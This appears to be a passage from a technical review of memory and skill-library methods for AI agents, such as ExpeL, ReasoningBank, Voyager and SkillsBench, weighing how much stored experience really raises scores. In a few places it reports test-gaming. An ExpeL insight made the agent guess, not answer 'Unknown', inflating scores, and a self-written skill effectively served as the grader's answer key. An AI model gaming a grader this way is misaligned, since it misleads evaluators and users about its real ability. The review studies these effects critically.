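In a second experiment, the researchers froze the stores that Mistral and Sonnet had built from corrections, then gave each store to the other model. Mistral's average success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet's store. Sonnet's average rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's store, a gain of 6.6 points (95% interval 1.8 to 11.9).

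Mistral also did much better with Sonnet's store than the 17.0% it averaged while building its own. But that average includes the first trial, when it had no lessons about the tasks. Mistral solved 23.7% on its fourth trial, so the advantage of Sonnet's store is smaller than the averages suggest.

The researchers treat the exchange as evidence that the stores contain more than cached answers, because a store full of one model's habits might have harmed the other. The exchange does show that a different model can use the rules. However, a list of correct answers would also help a different model, and both models attempted the same 97 tasks that had produced the rules. The stores even contained verified solutions to tasks that the first model had never solved. To show that the models exchanged more general knowledge, the researchers would need to test them on new banking tasks.

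### A case where memory made things worse

Stored reflections can also do harm if the early ones are wrong. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used reflection while training two small models on two grid puzzles and on HotpotQA. A model attempted a task, received feedback, wrote a reflection and tried again. Training then changed its weights to make the successful second attempt more likely without the reflection. The system also saved successful reflections for later training tasks.

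Olmo3-7B scored slightly higher without this memory (0.24 out of 1) than with it (0.20) on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model that reflects poorly may save inaccurate advice early on and then keep using it. In the other five combinations of model and task, removing memory lowered the score by up to 0.08 or made no difference. Replacing the reflections with the model's raw first attempt lowered the score in all six combinations.

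The Sokoban difference is small and could be due to chance. The weights also changed during training, so the difference reflects how memory affected training rather than what a fixed model gains from its notes.

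## ExpeL-style agents: carrying lessons to new tasks

A Reflexion agent retries the task it has just failed, so its notes may help only with that task. Lessons have to be more general to help with tasks the agent has never seen. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that practises on one set of tasks, writes general advice from the results, and then gets a single attempt at each task in another set. Two later systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, write their lessons while they work through a stream of tasks. All three projects reported clear gains, but when other researchers tested the two later systems with a newer model, those systems' gains mostly disappeared.

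### How ExpeL works

ExpeL has two phases of learning, followed by the test:

1. The agent works through the training tasks with Reflexion, with a limited number of retries. Every attempt goes into a pool, whether it succeeded or not.
2. A language model reads attempts from the pool and edits a list of insights, which starts empty. It sees either a failure and a success on the same task, or several successes on different tasks.
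3. For each new task, the software finds the past successes on the most similar tasks. The agent receives these as worked examples, along with the whole list of insights, and gets one attempt.

During the second phase, the model can add an insight, reword one, or vote one up or down. A new insight starts with a count of two. Each upvote or rewording adds one, each downvote subtracts one, and the software deletes any insight that reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because even a successful attempt can contain poor decisions and lead to bad advice.

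One insight from the ALFWorld household tasks was to consider how people normally use an item before searching for it. The plain ReAct agent looked for a pan in drawers, in cabinets and on countertops, but the agent with the insight went straight to the stove. An insight from the HotpotQA questions was that the answer might be in text the agent had already read. With this insight, the agent gave its best guess where it had previously answered "Unknown". Guessing can raise the score without any gain in knowledge, because a wrong guess scores the same as "Unknown". A customer might prefer the agent to answer "Unknown" rather than guess.

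### What the original tests found

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the agent and GPT-4 to write the insights. They practised on some tasks and tested on others, with the store fixed during the test:

| Version | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no stored experience | 28% | 40% |
| Insights only | 36% | 50% |
| Retrieved successes only | 31% | 55% |
| Full ExpeL | 39% | 59% |

Insights helped more with HotpotQA's questions, and examples helped more with ALFWorld's household tasks. The researchers suggest that answering questions depends on general guidelines, while household tasks depend on specific action sequences. On HotpotQA, insights alone added 8 points and examples alone added 3, which together equal the full agent's gain of 11. On ALFWorld, the separate gains add up to 25 points, but the full agent gained only 19, so their benefits partly overlapped.

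The study compared ExpeL with plain ReAct, which has no memory, and with a version of ExpeL close to a fresh instance, which drew its insights only from the few worked examples that every agent starts with. This version did no better than ReAct on HotpotQA, so extracting insights doesn't by itself explain ExpeL's gain. On ALFWorld, the researchers also replaced the similar past successes with randomly chosen ones, and the score fell from 59% to 42.5%, which shows that the relevance of the examples mattered, not just their number.

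In another control, people studied the agent's mistakes and wrote the insights by hand. This version scored 32% on HotpotQA, 7 points below full ExpeL. But GPT-4 had written the insights for full ExpeL, so the gap doesn't show that the agent learned more from its mistakes than people could. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, the score was also 32%. Without help from a stronger model, the agent therefore gained only 4 points from its own experience, and retrieved examples alone had already produced a gain of 3.

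Zhao and colleagues also tested whether insights from HotpotQA helped with FEVER, a benchmark on which the agent checks factual claims against Wikipedia. GPT-4 rewrote the insights for the new task, using a few FEVER examples. ReAct scored 63%, and the agent with the rewritten insights scored 70%. When GPT-4 rewrote the insights without seeing the examples, the agent scored 65%, so most of the gain depended on the examples. To find out how much the HotpotQA experience contributed, a tester would also need to have GPT-4 write advice from the FEVER examples alone.

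### Two successors and their reported gains

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns an agent's successful attempts into workflows, which are short routines with the details removed. In one example, an agent learns to find a place by name on a map website, then builds on that routine to find a place's zip code. The system uses a language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded, saves workflows only from attempts judged successful, and adds them to the agent's prompt for later tasks.

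*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from failures. It stores short pieces of advice, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. For each new task, it retrieves the advice from the most similar past tasks. As in Agent Workflow Memory, a language model judges success without seeing the correct answer. Its judgments were right 72.7% of the time on one group of shopping tasks.

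Both teams tested their systems on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Ouyang and colleagues left out the map tasks and used 684. They also ran Agent Workflow Memory on their own models, so its results are available for four models:

| Memory system | Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
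| Agent Workflow Memory, original test | GPT-4 | 23.5% | 35.5% | +12.0 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, later test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | +3.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, later test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | +0.9 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, later test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | −0.9 |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | +8.3 |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | +7.2 |
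| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | +4.6 |

The 12-point gain in the first row depends on the choice of baseline. The baseline agent, which scored 23.5%, received each web page in two formats, while the agent with workflows received only one. When the agent without memory also received only that format, it scored 15.0%, which would make the gain 20.5 points.

WebArena also creates many tasks by filling in the same template with different details, so a workflow from one task may nearly solve the next. To check this, Wang and colleagues tested the agent on about 200 tasks, each from a different template. It scored 33.2% with workflows and 20.5% without, a gain of 12.7 points. This suggests that some of the larger gain came from similar tasks, but that workflows also helped with different ones.

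Ouyang and colleagues later tested the same method and found little of the original gain. They used a different model, scaffold and selection of tasks, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered.

### Testing them again with a newer model

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested both systems with GPT-5-mini and a better scaffold on WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also require interpreting images) and SCUBA (267 tasks on customer-management software). They ran the full accumulation process three times in each condition, so the results include variation in what the agent happened to learn. They also told the model that wrote the lessons whether each attempt had really succeeded, which should have made the lessons more reliable than in the original systems.

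These are the average scores with the tasks in their usual order:

| Version | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% (−0.7) | 54.5% (−0.4) | 28.0% (−1.7) |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% (+1.5) | 55.6% (+0.7) | 31.1% (+1.4) |

Agent Workflow Memory lowered the average score on all three benchmarks. ReasoningBank raised it slightly, but its gain of 1.5 points on WebArena could be due to chance (p = 0.23). If memory made no difference, about 23% of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large. After three more runs, the gain was 1.4 points with p = 0.07. ReasoningBank may therefore have a small benefit in this setup, but one much smaller than the original 5 to 8 points.

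Scores changed more on individual websites than on average. Over the first three runs, ReasoningBank gained 7.0 points on shopping tasks and 5.4 on the code-hosting site, but lost 4.6 points on map tasks and 6.2 on tasks that involved several sites. With six runs, some gains and some losses by website were statistically significant, so memory probably did affect the agent, but the effects largely cancelled out.

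Synapse, an older method that shows the agent complete records of similar past tasks, scored 33.2% on SCUBA, higher than both systems that condense experience into workflows or advice. This is only one benchmark, but the result fits ExpeL's finding on ALFWorld that examples can help more than general lessons.

Memory also made scores vary more from run to run. Ye and colleagues divided the three benchmarks into 12 groups of tasks and measured this variation for each system. It was higher with memory than without in 17 of the 24 combinations of memory system and task group, and more than 50% higher in 11 of them. On WebArena's code-hosting tasks, for example, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

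However, three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and the pattern was weaker with other models. With ReasoningBank on WebArena, variation rose in 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One run was still not enough to get a reliable score with any of the models.

### What happened when the tasks came in a different order

Ye and colleagues then put the WebArena and VisualWebArena tasks in two random orders and repeated the three runs for each:

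| Task order | Workflow Memory, WebArena | ReasoningBank, WebArena | Workflow Memory, VisualWebArena | ReasoningBank, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 54.1% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| First shuffle | 49.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Second shuffle | 49.8% | 50.7% | 52.9% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, the agent scored 54.8% without memory. ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher in the usual order, but averaged 4.5 points lower over the two shuffled orders. Shuffling didn't hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, but Agent Workflow Memory did worse on both benchmarks.

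The size of the WebArena loss is less certain than it looks, because the results don't include a score without memory for each task order. Order could affect even an agent without memory, because some tasks change the website, for example by adding a post, and later tasks may then start from a different state. Running the agent without memory in each shuffled order would show whether this happened.

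### Why the gains disappeared

One proposed cause is that the usual order runs from easy tasks to hard ones. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate without memory along three sequences of tasks. In two of them, it started at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks can collect lessons from successes before it reaches harder ones. In a shuffled order, more of its early lessons may come from failures it doesn't understand. The shop's assistant couldn't count on starting with easy tasks, because developers don't sort their requests by difficulty.

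Many of the lessons also did not fit the environment. The researchers read a sample of ReasoningBank's memories and found repeated advice to use an API, a way for programs to exchange data directly. This advice was useless because the agent could use only a web browser. Other memories included advice to ask the user for confirmation, but the test had no user to reply, so an agent that followed this advice could keep waiting until it ran out of time.

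The agent reused some bad lessons because they had occasionally worked. When the map website failed to load a route, the agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance between the two places. This gave the correct answer in one task, so the agent saved the method as a reliable fallback. The earlier in a run it saved the method, the more often it used it in later map tasks. The agent found the method at different times in different runs and so developed different habits, which may explain some of the extra variation.

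Unclear tasks and faulty grading also produced misleading lessons. In one task, a user asked for something to help with teeth grinding, and the agent was expected to find a mouth guard in the online shop. It gave medical advice and failed, then saved a note about collecting more details from patients. In another task, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00. The grader rejected this because it didn't match the expected answer, "0", and the agent concluded that it should check for purchases under other accounts.

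To test this explanation, Ye and colleagues gave the model that wrote the lessons extra information: the grading criteria, a record of which actions had failed, and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. ReasoningBank's score rose by 2.9 points in the first shuffled order and 1.1 in the second. The researchers say this recovered 31% of the loss, apparently measuring the loss from ReasoningBank's score in the usual order. If the loss were measured from the score without memory, the recovery would be a little over 40%.

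In both shuffled orders, the improved system still scored below the agent without memory. It also had help that a deployed agent would rarely get, because the grading criteria can contain the correct answer.

The third proposed cause is that the newer model had less to learn. On the 684 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini scored 55.3% without memory, higher than the 53.9% that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored with ReasoningBank. Advice that helps a weaker model do something it otherwise couldn't may only distract a stronger model that can already do it.

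This can't be the whole explanation, because Ye and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model as in the original test. In their setup, ReasoningBank raised its WebArena score from 49.0% to 51.0%, compared with 46.7% to 53.9% originally. The two tests used different scaffolds and slightly different sets of tasks. Some of the original 7.2-point gain may therefore have depended on the scaffold, or on luck, since the original results have no margins of error.

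Ye and colleagues also found this problem outside web browsing, in a test on office software with a system that keeps its memory in files and can reorganise them. Average success fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

### The same experience in five coding models

A cleaner way to test the effect of model strength is to give several models the same stored experience. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 99 bug-fixing tasks from software projects. The experience came from a pool of 300 solved tasks, so the models had not gained it themselves. REM condenses each solved task into a document of about 270 tokens that covers where the bug was, what caused it, how to fix it and how to check the fix.

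The agent receives the most relevant document at the start of a new task. In the full version of REM, it also sees the edits and checks from the earlier solution if its own fix fails a test. The software shows it these details once and then removes them. In a separate condition, the researchers supplied the document that the benchmark lists as the right match, so that a poor search could not affect the result:

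| Model | No memory | Document only | Full REM | Correct document supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% | 21.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 47.5% | 50.5% |

The three models that scored lowest without memory gained 1.0 to 4.1 points with the document. The two strongest models did worse in every condition with memory. Opus 4.8 lost 8.1 points with the document alone, even though it had failed more than half the tasks without memory. It also lost 5.1 points when it received the correct document, so irrelevant search results can't be the only reason for the drop.

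Chen and colleagues suggest that the document gives a weaker agent a useful starting point but interrupts the reasoning of an agent that would have found the bug by itself. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Each result in the table comes from a single run, and a lucky run without memory would exaggerate all of Opus 4.8's losses. On Sonnet 4.5, the only model with three runs, full REM gained 2.7 points on average, which could be chance (p = 0.22).

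### Why a new model needs a new test

Stronger models don't always gain less from memory. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested a memory system on three sizes of the Qwen3 model, each of which wrote its own lessons. With a frozen store, the average gain across two tool-use benchmarks was 3.1 points for the smallest model, 3.0 for the middle one and 2.9 for the largest. When the system kept updating its store during the test, the gains were between 7 and 9 points and did not decline steadily with model size. Two other memory systems changed the same averages by between −2.5 and +0.4 points, so the system's design mattered more here than model size.

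The value of the store also depends on whether it contains something the model could not work out for itself. In *Learning on the Job*, Claude Sonnet 5 improved a great deal from corrections about a bank's rules, because it could not have worked out those rules by reasoning. General advice about how to search a website or find a bug is more likely to repeat what a capable model already does. The note about the shop's local database should stay useful after a model upgrade, while a lesson such as "read the error message before changing the code" may not.

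A gain measured on one model therefore doesn't carry over to its successor. If the shop's provider replaces the model in the fourth month, the company needs to run the new model with the old memory store and with an empty one. The assistant's earlier scores can't replace the run with an empty store, because a better model could outscore the old one even if the old notes made it perform worse.

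## Voyager-style agents: building a library of skills

Reflexion and ExpeL store advice, which the agent has to interpret each time it reads it. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stores a library of programs it can rerun. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested the agent with and without the library, then gave the library to a different agent. The library mostly made Voyager faster. Newer benchmarks show that good skills can also greatly raise success rates, but agents do not yet reliably write such skills themselves.

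### How Voyager builds its library

Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials and make tools from them, and they need each kind of tool to get the material for the next, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. Voyager controls its character with short JavaScript programs that GPT-4 writes. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt states the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible, lists what the agent owns, what is nearby and which tasks it has completed or failed, and asks for something that is not too hard. This step is the automatic curriculum.
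2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. It sees the five most relevant programs in the library and can call them from the new one.
3. The program runs in the game. GPT-4 reads any error messages, along with messages from the game (for example, that the agent needs two more planks), and revises the program.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 checks the agent's state and judges whether it has completed the task. If not, it suggests what to do next. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
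5. If the task succeeded, the agent saves the program with a short description written by GPT-3.5.

For a new task, GPT-3.5 first writes a rough suggestion of how to do it, and the software then looks for programs whose descriptions have a similar meaning. In 309 trial searches, the right program was among the top five results 96.5% of the time.

New programs can call earlier ones. For example, the program for making planks calls the one for gathering wood if the agent has no logs. The check in step 4 keeps most broken programs out of the library, but it sometimes makes mistakes. In one case it did not accept a piece of spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider.

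### The library during exploration

In the first test, each agent explored for up to 160 iterations, or rounds of writing and running code. Wang and colleagues ran each version three times and recorded how many iterations it took to make its first tool of each kind. They also tested AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into smaller ones and attempts each in turn:

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
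|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

The library made little difference to wooden and stone tools, probably because it held few programs that early. The full agent reached iron eight iterations sooner, but the times varied so much between runs that this could be chance. Only the full agent made a diamond tool, but it did so only once, and by chance alone a single success in six runs is equally likely to come from either agent.

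The number of different items the agents found is somewhat better evidence. Without the library, Voyager's discoveries levelled off later in the run. Other parts of the agent mattered too. Replacing the curriculum with tasks in random order reduced the number of items by 93%, and removing the check on whether a task had succeeded reduced it by 73%.

### The same library in a new world

Both versions of Voyager began the exploration test with no experience. The second test comes closer to comparing an agent that has accumulated memory with a fresh one. Wang and colleagues put the agents in a new world with empty inventories and gave them four new tasks, with a limit of 50 iterations. GPT-4 divided each task into steps, so the agents did not use the curriculum. Voyager had not made any of the four required items in its three exploration runs, but it had made similar ones, such as a diamond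 sword and a water bucket.

The table shows how many of three trials succeeded, with the average number of iterations in brackets:

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 (19) | 2 (36) | 1 (39) | 0 |
| Golden sword | 3 (18) | 3 (30) | 1 (30) | 0 |
| Lava bucket | 3 (21) | 3 (27) | 0 | 0 |
| Compass | 3 (18) | 3 (26) | 2 (30) | 0 |
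| All trials | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The library added only one success, the most it could have added, because the version without it failed only once. The benefit is clearer in the number of iterations, which fell by between 22% and 47%. The saving on the diamond pickaxe is probably larger than these numbers suggest, since the figure of 36 iterations seems to leave out the failed trial.

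Three trials per task support only rough claims. An agent with a 40% chance of success would pass three trials in a row about 6% of the time. On the lava bucket task, the difference of six iterations is small compared with the variation between runs. But the library saved iterations on all four tasks, so it very likely made the agent faster, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

The version without the library is a no-memory baseline, because it could not retrieve programs. A fresh instance could have saved a program in one step of a task and reused it in a later step, so it might have been faster than the version in the table. The gain from earlier experience would then be smaller.

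Most of Voyager's lead over AutoGPT came from its scaffold. Even without the library, Voyager succeeded in 11 trials and AutoGPT in none. In the paper's best-known comparison, Voyager made wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, and it would still have been about 13 times faster without the library. One likely reason is that AutoGPT treated a step as complete if its code ran without an error, while Voyager checked whether it had the item. AutoGPT was also at a disadvantage because it was not designed for Minecraft, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it.

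### Giving the library to another agent

AutoGPT failed all 12 trials on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. This is a transplant test, in which testers give the store that one agent built to another agent and change nothing else.

A skill that helps the agent that learned it may not help another agent. Voyager's saved programs might work only with its own prompts, or with the way it checks and repairs its code. If another agent also does better with them, at least some of their value must lie in the programs themselves. This matters to a company that wants to change agents. If the shop's assistant wrote a release script that relies on a tool only that product has, the script may be useless after the switch.

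The evidence from this transplant is fairly weak. If the library had no effect and four of the 24 AutoGPT trials succeeded by luck, all four successes would be in the trials with the library about 5% of the time. AutoGPT also gained the machinery for finding programs, so a stricter test would include a copy with an empty library or with irrelevant programs. Both agents used GPT-4 and controlled the game through the same functions, so the result shows that the skills can move between scaffolds but doesn't test whether they can move between models. The exchange of stores between Mistral and Sonnet did test that.

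An agent given a skill library still needs to be able to use it. AutoGPT succeeded in four trials with the library, fewer than the 11 in which Voyager succeeded without it.

### Testing transfer across more kinds of work

The Voyager results date from 2023 and come from one game. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer agents can reuse learned procedures in web research, programming puzzles, software repair and office work. The agents learned from 528 training tasks, then attempted 267 different ones. The benchmark included a test task only if at least one training task called for the same procedure, so there was always something useful to learn.

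In one programming puzzle, for example, the agent must count the ways a long string of letters can be rotated to match another. Agents often copied out every rotation, which worked on the short examples but was too slow for the long ones. The reusable lesson is to use a faster search method whenever a task involves rotations of a long string.

Gao and colleagues compared three automatic methods. Memento retrieves the most similar past case, ReasoningBank retrieves short pieces of advice, and GEPA rewrites a single prompt that the agent uses for every task. They also tested a set of curated skills, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had extracted from the training runs of three other models, with human experts settling disagreements about which procedures were the same. These are the average changes in score, in points, compared with an agent that had learned nothing:

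| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B | Settings where the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memento | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 | 7 of 24 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | 6 of 24 |
| GEPA | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 | 4 of 24 |
| Curated skills | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 | 0 of 24 |

Each setting is a combination of model, scaffold and type of work. The curated skills helped in all 24 settings, even though they came from runs that none of the tested models had produced. No automatic method helped in all of them, but each setting has only 56 to 86 tasks, so a method with a real gain of two or three points everywhere could still show a few losses by chance. The largest losses are too big to be due to chance. With Memento, Qwen3.5-27B's score on software repair fell from 45.8% to 9.5% in one scaffold but rose by 2.9 points in the other.

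The agent with curated skills also had help that a deployed agent would not get, because the researchers had labelled each test task with the procedures it needed and used those labels to choose the agent's skills. Gao and colleagues conclude that the automatic methods fall short both in extracting useful procedures and in matching them to tasks. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two problems, but testers could do so by giving the agent the curated skills without the labels and letting it search for the right one.

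Voyager's time savings did not reliably appear here either. The curated skills reduced the number of turns in four of the six combinations of model and scaffold, by at most 8.8%. With Gemma, they increased it by 8% in one scaffold and 33% in the other.

### Skills written by people and by agents

Many current agents can load skills in a standard format, a folder with written instructions and sometimes scripts or reference files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such skills on 87 tasks, including flood analysis, financial reports and intrusion detection. Skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. All 18 improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

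The average is probably higher than it would be on ordinary work, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also acknowledge that they did not test a placebo of the same length, so extra text may account for some of the gain.

In three of these combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills. One session read the task and wrote the skills, with instructions not to solve the task itself. A new session then attempted the task with only those skills:

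| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills lowered the score by 8 to 12 points. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the loss was much smaller, averaging 1.3 points over seven combinations, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. The two figures are hard to compare because both the models and the tasks changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that some tasks were replaced between versions and that others kept their names but had new instructions or skills.

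Li and colleagues read a small sample of the logs to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. That would explain the lack of gain but not the loss, since an unopened skill should leave the score unchanged. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the time for the task. Other skills contained confident mistakes. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent's answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Li and colleagues later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading too, so this example is debatable. The clearest success was a skill that was effectively an answer key, because it listed the exact items the grader would check.

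This is also a poor test of learning in deployment, because the agent wrote its skills before doing the task, whereas Voyager saved a program only after running it and checking the result.

### Why another benchmark found a gain

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that skills written by agents did help. It used 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from *SkillsBench*, with several variants of each. A model wrote skills from one variant, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them on all the variants. The agent's pass rate was 10.2% without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people. With skills from four automatic methods, it averaged between 27% and 31%. The best combination of method and model reached 38.8%, about 45% of the way from the rate without skills to the rate with human-written ones.

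The skills worked about as well on the other variants as on the one they came from, so the agent was not just repeating a saved answer.

The two benchmarks disagree partly because their agents had different success rates without skills. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent usually failed without skills, so a bad skill could cause few new failures. In *SkillsBench*, the three agents that lost points had passed between 36% and 47% of tasks without skills. Practice does not seem to be the main reason, because the method that wrote skills in one pass, without attempting the task, gained about as much as the method that attempted the task and revised its skills.

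Outside feedback may matter more over more rounds of revision. In a test with four rounds, accuracy rose briefly and then dropped when the model reviewed its own work, but rose steadily when the model could question a teacher that had seen the human-written skills. But this test covered only three tasks and one model. In the main results, which used fewer rounds, the method with a teacher did slightly worse on average than the one without.

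Unlike Voyager's skills, which are code, almost all of the self-written skills contained only written instructions, so the agent still had to turn most of them into working code each time it used them. By comparison, about a third of the human-written skills included scripts.

Even a good skill helps only if the agent loads it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on 84 *SkillsBench* tasks. Curated skills helped most when the researchers told the agent to load them. The benefit fell substantially when the agent had to decide which skills to load, and again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant ones. A library that grows for months will create the same problem, since the agent will have more skills to choose from.

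The shop assistant's release script has an advantage over most of these self-written skills because the assistant worked out the right steps through several failed attempts before saving it. *SkillEvolBench* is designed to test skills learned this way. Agents build a library from one set of tasks, using feedback on their results, and then attempt different tasks with the library frozen. Its controls include an agent with no skills and a full-history control, which receives the raw records of earlier attempts.

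## Rolling memory back to date when a gain appeared

Comparing an agent that has accumulated memory with a fresh one shows how much the memory helps on the day of the test. If the shop assistant's notes raise the score by seven points in the third month, the company still doesn't know whether they became useful in the first week or the last, or whether they once helped more. A tester can find out by restoring earlier versions of the memory and running the same tasks with each.

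### Saving and restoring snapshots

The company has to start saving snapshots early, because it can't recreate an old store later. The procedure has five steps:

1. Copy everything the agent has stored at regular intervals, such as every night, and give each copy a date and a number.
2. Keep a log of what the agent wrote, changed or deleted, what feedback it received, and every change to the model, tools or instructions.
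3. Restore each snapshot into a clean copy of the deployment, with the same pinned model and scaffold every time.
4. Run the probe set several times on each copy, with the store frozen.
5. Run the fresh instance over the same hours and subtract its score from the score of each snapshot.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does much of this for agents made with Google's Agent Development Kit. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory every time the agent writes to it, and keeps a log of the writes. To roll back, it restores the chosen snapshot, deletes all later ones, then tries to update the search index to match. A tester should therefore run it on a copy of the deployment and check that the index contains nothing newer than the snapshot.

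Google's Vertex AI can return a single memory to an earlier version, but dating a gain requires restoring all the memories from the same moment. *Git Context Controller* (2025) describes an agent that saves its memory and program files together in Git, a version-control program. This suits an agent with a skill library, because a restored note will match the script it mentions.

Leaving the memory alone and telling the agent to ignore everything after a certain date works badly. Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a long conversation and told it to answer as if the later part had never happened. The model scored 19.3% on questions about the earlier state, compared with 36.1% when software restored the earlier memory. The real advantage of restoring is probably larger, because the software had to work out which snapshot a request such as "undo the update about Paris" referred to, and its first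 choice was right only 20.5% of the time. A tester can avoid that problem by choosing snapshots by number.

### Binary search

Suppose the company has 64 nightly snapshots, about three months of working days. The fresh copy scores 48% and the latest snapshot 55%. If the score rose once and stayed there, the tester can find the date by binary search. They start with snapshot 32. If it scores close to 55%, the rise had already happened, so they search the first half. Otherwise they search the second. Each test halves the number of possible dates, so six tests narrow the 64 dates to one.

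Chance can make any of these decisions wrong. If each one is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, all six are correct only 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). More runs per snapshot make the search safer. Suppose scores vary by 3 points (one standard deviation) between runs on the same store, and the tester compares each snapshot's average with the midpoint, 51.5%:

| Runs per snapshot | Each decision correct | All six correct | Total runs |
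|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 46% | 6 |
| 2 | 95% | 74% | 12 |
| 4 | 99% | 94% | 24 |

These figures assume that the tester already knows the scores of the fresh copy and the latest snapshot accurately, which takes further runs.

An early mistake in the search can make the date wrong by weeks. Suppose the change came at snapshot 20, but an unlucky run made snapshot 32 score like the fresh copy. The tester would then search only the snapshots after 32, and because those all score high, the search would end at snapshot 33. The tester can easily catch this mistake by testing snapshots 32 and 33 again, which would show no difference. The tester should always repeat the final pair before trying to explain the change.

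### When the score changes more than once

Binary search can give a wrong date even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose the assistant saves its note about the database on day 10, deletes it in a clean-up on day 20, and learns the same lesson again on day 50. Snapshot 32 scores low, so the search moves to the second half and settles on day 50. The tester never learns that the assistant also had the gain from day 10 to day 20. If the score instead rises a little every week, the search still returns a single date, but that date means little because the gain was gradual.

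The Mem0 experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* had a result that rose and fell. The agent built its store from 256 training dialogues, and the researchers tested it along the way on 50 fixed questions from a dataset called IdeaBench. They used three random orders of the dialogues and two limits on the size of the store. These are the average gains over a reset copy, in percentage points:

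| Training dialogues so far | Gain with an 8,192-token limit | Average over both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | +7.10 | +3.18 |
| 128 | −10.43 | −10.38 |
| 256 | −13.93 | −11.60 |

A tester who compared only the final store with an empty one would have found a loss and had no reason to look for an earlier gain.

However, the early gain is much less certain than the later loss. The store levelled off at 3,858 tokens and never reached either limit, so the two sets of runs were in effect repeats of the same experiment. The averages imply that the other set showed a change of about −0.7 points after 64 dialogues and −9.3 after 256, so only the loss appeared in both sets. A full store can't explain the loss. Condensing the records at regular intervals cut the store to about 1,800 tokens, but the final gains were still negative.

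Mem0's writing during the test shifted the starting point only slightly, but its effect could have been different at later checkpoints.

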